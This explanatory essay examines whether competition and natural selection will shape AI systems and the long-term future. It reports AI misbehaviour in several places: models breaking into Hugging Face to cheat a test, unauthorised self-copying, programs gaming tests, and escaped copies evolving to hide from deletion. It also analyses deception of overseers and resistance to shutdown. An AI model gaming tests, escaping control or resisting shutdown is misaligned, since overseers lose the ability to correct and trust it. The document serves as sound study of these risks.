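When a company withholds a model from the public, outsiders can't misuse it through the company's products, but staff can still use it. An Anthropic mathematician worked with an unreleased version of Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Companies can also use such models to write code and design their successors, so a developer that withholds its best model may still be advancing as fast as it can.

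A model can be dangerous even when only its developer uses it. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so delaying its release could not have prevented the attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The frameworks differ in how they cover internal use. Google DeepMind requires its deployment precautions against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, though it also requires precautions for high-risk internal use of models that can do AI research. OpenAI requires precautions during development for models that reach its highest threshold, whether or not it plans to release them.

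Companies can also limit who uses a model or its riskier abilities. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass filters that block dangerous requests. According to Business Today, developers are considering offering their strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would reduce misuse, but a company might also limit access because a very large model costs too much to run for everyone, or because rivals could learn from its answers. An observer who doesn't know a company's reasons cannot tell whether limiting access is a sacrifice.

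### Rivals that copy each other's precautions

Competing AI developers copy each other's good practices as well as their haste. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its safety reports and credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria. GovAI notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and others followed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

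A company gives up little by sharing a safety method that does not improve its products, so this cooperation is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay. Some of the cooperation is also a response to law. OpenAI published a further framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. Companies still judge most of their own compliance. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the latest version of the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside checks.

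### Rivalry between the United States and China

American politicians and companies often argue that safety rules would let China win the AI race. President Donald Trump has made winning it a top priority for national security and the economy, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In September 2026 he dismissed calls for international guardrails, writing that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The US government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

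Rivalry with China may not be the main cause of this policy. Trump has opposed regulation in many other industries, so he might have resisted rules on AI anyway. Companies that would have to follow the rules also have a reason to emphasise the Chinese threat.

The argument for speed also depends on the United States and China having the same goal. Several American companies openly aim to build AGI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using existing AI, and sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. But the leaders of China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have also spoken of building AI that matches or surpasses people, and the government would not reveal a secret project in a public plan. The evidence therefore suggests different priorities more than entirely different goals. If China's government mainly wants wider use of AI, the United States could be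 repeating the mistake of the missile gap, when it rushed to catch up with the Soviet Union, which was actually behind.

The United States has not always acted as if it were in an all-out race. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell China more powerful AI chips than before. That decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, although supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

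In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov and colleagues (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. The G20 is a group of the world's largest economies that includes the United States and China. Governments can therefore agree on cooperative wording, but the documents reveal little about their plans, because diplomats avoid accusing one another in joint statements.

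### The proposed Manchester Compact

The United States and China have made at least one narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a much broader "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree to when Britain leads it in 2027.

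10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

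Britain's stance may reflect this advice more than its place in the AI race. It also has fewer leading developers than the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London, so it would probably lose less from slower progress. Without competition between countries, Britain could still want safety rules, but it would need an international agreement less.

The four aims set no limit on how fast or capable AI may become, and Burnham has not announced penalties for countries that ignore them. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

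American participation in an international AI agreement is uncertain. The United States did not attend the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, partly because of concerns about the host country. But the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the United States chose AI as a focus for the 2026 summit, which it was due to host. An agreement without the United States would leave out the home country of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company.

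Independent inspections could matter even without a limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying its most capable models if necessary, but only when it has strong evidence that all of those competitors have contained the risk. At present it has to judge this largely from what they choose to publish. Inspectors trusted by every company could supply that evidence, as inspectors did for missiles under the 1987 treaty, and the promise to delay could then take effect.

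## Whether natural selection will shape AI systems

Competition between developers also affects which AI systems survive. Each company keeps the versions that do well, drops the others and builds its next version from what it kept. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this amounts to natural selection, and that it will probably produce AI systems that act against people's interests.

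### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's argument has five steps:

1. AI systems differ, new ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Under those conditions, selection favours whatever traits help a system spread.
3. Among AI systems, these traits will include selfishness towards humans, such as deceiving overseers, gaining power and being hard to switch off.
4. Companies and governments in competition with one another will not select strongly enough against these traits.
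5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish towards humans.

AI systems vary, inherit features and spread at different rates. Inheritance here requires only that new versions resemble old ones, not that they copy them exactly. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, the rival that had overtaken Explorer.

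It is much less clear that selection will favour selfishness towards humans. To argue that it will, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so closely tied into daily work that removing it would cause chaos. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives to influence later systems. Similarly, a system that breaks the law when it can do so unnoticed has more options than one that never does, and may earn its owner more.

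He also doubts that AI systems will evolve to cooperate with people. Animals often help relatives, or partners who can return the favour. AI systems are not related to us, and once they can do everything better than people, they would gain little from our help.

### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads its bearer's information at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer intends this. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that unknowingly makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

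The philosophers Boudry and Friederich would call an AI system selfish in the ordinary sense only if it understood its own situation and aimed to keep existing, whatever its designers wanted. Such a system might find ways to survive that nobody had tested for. A system without that motive would be more likely to repeat whatever had helped it spread before, which could be harmless.

A trait can help something spread without giving it a desire to dominate. People breed more cocker spaniels because they like their floppy ears and fluffy fur, so one could say that the dogs' genes manipulate their owners, but nobody would conclude that a spaniel wants to dominate the household. Hendrycks therefore needs a further reason to think that the traits that help AI systems spread will harm people or come with a drive to survive. His example of the deeply embedded system gives a reason to expect harm but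 not a drive to survive, since a company could be stuck with a faulty system that wants nothing at all.

Some researchers expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation even without natural selection, because a system cannot achieve its goals after someone switches it off. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside, so their reply to Hendrycks does not refute it.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

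Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His definition covers any process with variation, inheritance and unequal success, including the breeding of farm animals. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild species, whose reproduction nobody controls. Selection has made some dogs less aggressive, because breeders have often favoured gentle, obedient animals and owners often kill dogs that attack people, or keep those dogs from breeding.

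To show how much such differences matter, Boudry and Friederich use "Darwinian spaces", a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A researcher places a population on several scales rather than asking only whether it evolves by natural selection. The scales include how accurately the population copies itself and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Textbook cases of natural selection score highly on all of them, while marginal cases meet the minimum conditions but may evolve very differently. The table covers three of the differences they discuss.

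| | Animals in the wild | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small and random | Often large and deliberate |
| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents | Developers combine ideas from many systems |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Each difference weakens the comparison with wild animals. A wild species usually evolves a complex trait through many small changes, while engineers can remove a trait in a single redesign or copy a better one from a rival. Boudry and Friederich consider the bottom row the most important, because breeders with foresight can select against traits that would otherwise spread.

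The scales have no units, so the framework cannot show how much foresight is enough. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety, since Boudry and Friederich use the word to mean only that people control reproduction. For example, people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Competition does not always defeat careful selection. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's poor security helped to bankrupt the company. But a plane crash is sudden and obvious, and it kills the airline's own customers. Buyers have less reason to avoid an AI system whose harm builds up slowly or falls on other people, as the harm from leaded petrol did.

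### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control fades. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

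Their evidence includes Tierra, a simulated world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Selfish behaviour can therefore evolve without motives, since none of these programs had any. But Ray designed his programs to copy themselves freely, while AI companies still control the copying of their systems.

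Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the most successful versions become the starting point for further versions. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his PNAS response, points out that people chose the coding tests that determine success. The process is therefore still breeding by the original paper's definition.

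The biologists' objection to comparing AI systems with farm animals is harder to answer. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape, so they never risked losing control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or evade them. As The NESS (2026), a science blog, observes, people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, so domestication offers no precedent.

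Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that write code and use the internet. He is right that ability alone does not give a system a reason to escape, but an ordinary task can. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so to cheat on a test, which required no drive to survive.

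The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and share. A company may select for obedience, while a social media platform selects for holding users' attention and criminals select for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues think these varied pressures look more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred their animals without a central plan, and that varied tastes make it less likely that every system will become selfish in the same way. He is right that the market is still a form of breeding, but some traits suit many different buyers. For example, a willingness to ignore rules could help both a spammer and an impatient business.

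In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that governments should act before scientists are certain, because the possible damage includes the collapse of society. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accepted that this ability did not come from evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames excessive fear of nuclear power for many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how close the danger is.

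Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape human control at some point, through an accident or malice, and would be very hard to eliminate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of his response, notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The parasite comparison is reassuring only while escaped systems depend on people, for example to keep power stations running. Cyanobacteria, unlike parasites, did not depend on most of the microbes that their oxygen harmed.

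### What human selectors miss

Many of the people who select AI systems want them to be useful soon. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from the Flemish academy of sciences, describes selection as depending on how useful AI agents are to users and how efficiently they do their tasks. A business choosing between two systems can compare how much time each will save this month, but not easily how hard each will be to remove in five years, and it may not care about harm to outsiders. People can look ahead, unlike blind selection, but this helps only with the traits they check.

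A system that is hard to remove could spread even if people chose it at every step. Boudry compares such harmful products to cigarettes, which companies made as addictive as they could, and blames human intentions rather than evolution. Whether intentions or evolution is to blame matters more for the remedy than for the harm. Rules on testing and sales could change what people select, but they would do little about systems that spread without anyone's consent.

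People can also select for the wrong thing by accident. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes two failures of GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one, a program deleted a test's target file, and the test then gave full marks to every program that ran. In the other, a program satisfied a limit on processor use by sleeping forever. The experimenters controlled all the copying, so these were failures of selective breeding rather than natural selection.

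Suppose cheating raises an AI system's test score by 5 points when nobody notices and lowers it by 50 when testers catch it. Cheating then raises the average score as long as testers catch fewer than one attempt in 11. A developer that keeps the highest-scoring systems could therefore select for a tendency to cheat while believing it is selecting for ability.

Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolves. This is a good objection to stories about systems that plot to survive, but cheating on tests can spread without plotting. In his later essay, Boudry argues that a released model's future does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. Yet he has also argued that developers retrain models that appear deceptive, which selects against deception. If so, the future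 of a line of models depends partly on whether developers notice its deception.

Some dangerous traits may also appear too rarely for testers to see. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. A system that fails badly once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of getting through a thousand trials without such a failure, but it will fail about 100 times in a million uses. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, they could miss failures that happen only in conditions they did not test.

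Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals and plants by outward traits, without understanding the underlying genetics. But breeding sometimes went wrong for that reason, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A developer can withdraw a bad AI system, as a farmer could stop planting a bad potato, but only while the developer controls all the copies.

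People may also let AI systems design and choose their own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection either, because the systems could plan ahead. But that foresight would protect people only if the systems still shared human aims. This case fits neither scenario well, since AI systems act as the breeder and people are no longer in control.

### Signs of a move to an ecosystem

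In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and its surroundings, which the table lists with examples of possible signs that human control is weakening.

| Property | Breeder scenario | Sign of a move to an ecosystem |
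|---|---|---|
| Copying | People approve new copies | Systems start copies that nobody approved |
| Inheritance | People decide which memories, tools and code to keep | Systems pass these on without review |
| Variation | People make or check the changes | Systems rewrite or combine themselves unchecked |
| Selection | Tests and customers determine which versions last | Versions last because they avoid deletion or obtain computing power |
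| Access to the outside world | Systems run in closed environments | Systems can rent computers and install themselves |

One of these signs alone would not be enough. An escaped system that made only exact copies of itself, as most computer viruses do, could cause great damage, but it would not evolve, because selection would have no differences to act on. The clearest evidence of an ecosystem would be an inherited trait that became more common over several generations of copies without anyone selecting for it.

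To make such changes visible, Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's instructions, memories and tools came from. Investigators would have no such records for escaped copies, so they would have to capture some copies and compare them, as biologists do with viruses.

Rana and Singh would ban systems from acquiring cloud computing by themselves or installing themselves unsupervised. They would also require safeguards such as independent logs of risky actions and tests of whether a system accepts being shut down. None of these limits is numerical, but a threshold could be set for the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. If a copy makes another every ten days and lasts eight days on average, that number is 0.8, and a single escaped copy leads to an average of five copies in total,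 including itself, before the copying stops. If copies last 20 days, each makes two more and the population grows. Even a number below 1 is not completely safe, because any new copy may be a variant that lasts longer.

Evolution could also be revealed if repeated attempts to delete the copies become less effective. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one escaped copy in 10,000 can hide and passes on that ability. Each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but half of those that can hide, and the survivors then multiply to restore the population to its original size. The first two purges each remove about 99% of all copies, but the third removes 89% and the fourth only 54%.

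A decline like this would be strong evidence of natural selection if earlier survivors had passed on their ability to hide to later ones. Investigators would first have to rule out the possibility that a human attacker was improving the software between purges, because that could produce the same figures.

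## Whether competition will decide the long-term future

Predictions that competition will shape the far future assume that nobody will end it, as someone could end the evolution of escaped AI copies by deleting them all. It might have to continue for millions of years. Some writers expect it to last that long and to remove much of what people value. Others expect an early winner to end it, or think it would do less damage than it might appear.

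### What unchecked evolution might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the pessimistic case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is full of intelligent activity that nobody experiences. In another, minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because those that take time off for music or friends earn less and make fewer copies of themselves.

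Bostrom argues that pleasures such as dancing and joking survive today partly because they are useful. Someone who dances well or tells good jokes shows health and intelligence that are hard to fake. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by letting others inspect them, selection would stop favouring these displays.

A small difference in growth rates would be enough to decide which population dominates in the long run. Suppose two equal populations of digital workers compete. One reinvests everything and grows 10% a year, while the other spends a twentieth of its earnings on leisure and grows 9.5%. After about 1,000 years, the second population makes up only 1% of the total. It still grows until resources run out, after which the first population can gain only at its expense.

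Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could tax or ban the behaviour that competition would otherwise favour. It might be a world democracy or a dictatorship.

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that human values came from harsh competition. This shows that competition can produce things worth valuing, but not that it will keep them when conditions change. For example, the ancestors of whales had feet, which were lost as their descendants adapted to living in water.

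### Hanson's race outwards

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. A colony grows at one star and then launches many small craft, or "seeds". Each seed that survives the voyage starts a colony elsewhere. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that settlers differ in how they behave.

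At the leading edge, each colony leaves exactly one new colony on average. If it could leave more, some settlers would launch sooner, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead without dying out. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that a line of colonies can sustain:

front speed = *x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*)

Here *x* is the length of each voyage, *v* is the speed of a seed and *s* is how long a colony grows before launching.

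Suppose a voyage covers 50 light-years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony that starts with the resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years can launch 1,000 seeds after about 100 years. The frontier of settlement then advances 50 light-years every 200 years. Other settlers spend enough on comforts that their resources double only every 11 years, so they launch after 110 years. After 100,000 years they are about 1,200 light-years behind, and faster settlers have already claimed the best stars.

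In Hanson's model, these winners will wait any length of time for an investment that lets their descendants keep up with the front, so they are not impatient in the economist's sense. They strip each star because they are leaving it, and the loss therefore falls on whoever comes later.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He offers the model as a baseline to compare other scenarios against, and neither praises nor condemns the life it describes.

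### Settled territory

Speed matters much less behind the front. Hanson assumes that an invader would lose more than it gained by conquering even a moderately developed star system, so the first colonists can keep what they hold. A region's later population then depends on which colonists stayed when the seeds left.

Leaving some people behind barely slows the front-runners. In the example above, a colony that sets aside 1% of its resources for those who stay delays its launch by less than two months. If every later colony does the same, their lineage takes about 276,000 years to fall one voyage behind. Selection against staying is so weak that Hanson thinks the habits of those who stay could be almost arbitrary. In 1998 he expected few colonists to remain far behind the front, but by 2008 he thought even a few could repopulate the region.

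Most settled space will eventually lie far behind the frontier. Competition at the frontier could therefore determine how many resources remain in that space without determining what its inhabitants value.

Selection at the front also needs many generations. If each voyage covered 50 light-years, settlers would go through 2,000 generations in crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. *Space races* observes that long-range settlement would involve few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson excludes that case from his model by assuming that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage.

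### Three ways to end the pressure

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed, and nobody chose the change for humanity as a whole.

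Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent such a future.

| Condition | How it could end the pressure | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| World government | It bans practices that pay but that people do not want | None has ever existed, and one might not last |
| Strong coordination | Rivals agree to hold back and enforce the agreement | Cheating may be hard to detect |
| Strong defensive advantage | Groups can ignore their rivals and still keep their territory | Future weapons may favour attackers |

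A 2015 programming contest shows how hard detection can be. The organisers asked for software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly passed fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi thinks rivals might one day build machines together to enforce their treaties, but they would face the same problem.

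Isolation gave some hunter-gatherers a defensive advantage, but only until ships improved. The Andaman Islanders, for example, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them. A world government could also be temporary. Even if it lasted a million years, that would be a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

Assadi multiplies the chances that each condition will be missing to obtain a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

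P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these probabilities is 50%, the minimum probability is 12.5%, assuming humanity survives. Assadi concludes that to dismiss the possibility, one must be very confident that at least one condition will hold. But moderate confidence in each condition can be enough for that. If each has a 78% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the minimum is only about 1%.

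The product is a true minimum only if the list includes everything that could prevent an evolutionary future, and it does not. Competition might continue without changing what people value, because there are too few generations or because every set of values competes equally well. It might also lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, expect markets under democratic control to keep serving people's preferences even across interstellar distances. This would need enforceable rules, however, which comes close to Assadi's strong coordination.

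Two other candidates do not really add to the list. AI systems might hold their goals fixed forever, but this would only prevent drift from within. They would still need one of the three conditions to deal with rivals. People might also come to share the same values. Assadi treats this as a route to coordination, which is reasonable because people who want the same outcome have little to compete over.

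### How an early lead could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could let whoever leads at the right moment determine much of what follows. In the past, rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. He thinks AGI could remove each of these obstacles.

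A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and store copies of the AGI in several places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still interpreted the constitution the same way. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values. Invention might also run out, which would remove one of the main forces that overturn early leads in business.

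A government could make its power permanent in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it could use them to become secure for the next 20, and then for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If its risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves with each new period, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. The argument therefore requires the risk in each period to keep shrinking even as the periods grow longer.

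Space settlement could lock in the outcome even without a single ruler. If star systems are easy to defend, the way settlers first divide them might last indefinitely. MacAskill thinks that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could power small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Settlement would then take only one generation, so frontier selection would have almost no opportunity to act. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

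Goldstein and Salib think competition will keep redistributing power. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners trade, rivals invent substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. They also note that no institution in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance that a leading account of lock-in assumes. And they think a group that protects its values by cutting itself off from unwelcome arguments loses allies and converts.

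The oil and steel examples are weaker evidence that a government would lose its dominance than that a company would. The US government broke up Standard Oil, but no higher authority could break up a dominant world power. No such power has existed so far, but this is also limited evidence that none will, because no past ruler had the technology MacAskill describes. Goldstein and Salib make a stronger objection when they ask how one institution would become dominant in the first place. MacAskill answers that AI will improve itself so fast that a small lead will soon become decisive.

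### Why selection might not favour selfishness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that competition favours selfish values at all. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can follow the same strategy and use the resources differently later. Assadi traces an early version of this argument to Shulman's *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012). Shulman asks how far "Locusts", who want only to expand, could outcompete "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into homes for happy people.

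Evolution gave animals immediate drives to eat and breed, rather than the motives of Christiano's altruist, because animals seldom plan towards distant goals. People plan further ahead but cannot reliably pass their values to their children. If future minds can plan far ahead and reliably pass on their values, Christiano expects selection to favour whoever cares most about the distant future, much as patient savers accumulate wealth. Because most self-interest concerns the near term, he expects it to lose influence to altruism.

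His reply fails when altruists are unwilling to use the winning strategy. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines locusts that burn whole galaxies to travel 1% faster. Anyone who wants the galaxies for something else has a reason not to copy the locusts. Good agents may also refuse to lie, steal or cause suffering, or may have to protect fragile human bodies. Agents that don't care what their successors value also save the resources needed to check those values.

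Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an ordinary arms race, where both sides would prefer an agreement to spend less. Locusts want to burn resources, so they would gain nothing from agreeing to stop.

How much a civilisation loses through restraint depends on how much space there is to win. Suppose the two civilisations start 1,000 light-years apart and burning makes the locusts 1% faster. The slower civilisation still gets first to every star in a ball about 100,000 light-years across, roughly the width of the Milky Way, because it starts closer to them. The locusts get first to all the others. If burning makes them 10% faster, the ball is only about 10,000 light-years across. The slower civilisation therefore loses little in a small contest but a great deal in an unlimited one, unless both sides already travel so close to the speed of light that burning adds almost no speed.

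The slower civilisation also has to defend what it reaches. Carlsmith is not confident that defence will beat attack in space, though he often meets people who are. A commenter on his talk guesses that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and more precautions would be needed if attackers had the advantage.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements concern facts that someone could investigate.

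| Premise | Who relies on it | Who questions it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers must make many short voyages | Hanson | MacAskill | How much damage dust does to very fast craft |
| Defenders can hold star systems | Hanson, MacAskill | Carlsmith | The physics of long-range weapons |
| Minds can cheaply keep their values unchanged | Christiano | Carlsmith | Whether AI systems keep their goals through retraining, and at what cost |
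| A small lead in AI becomes decisive | MacAskill | Goldstein and Salib | Whether leaders pull further ahead as AI does more of the research |

Researchers can already begin to study retraining and the size of AI leads, whereas evidence about war between stars will be indirect for a long time. Tests of retraining would cover only a few generations of AI systems, so they could miss changes in values that are rare in any one generation but could become likely over thousands. Checking AI systems against a stored original, as MacAskill proposes, could catch such changes, but those in charge would still have to want to reverse them.

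Evidence cannot settle how bad an evolutionary future would be. Experiments on whether conscious minds work better than unconscious ones might make Bostrom's first scenario seem more or less likely, but they could not show whether a universe full of busy, unconscious machines would be worth having.
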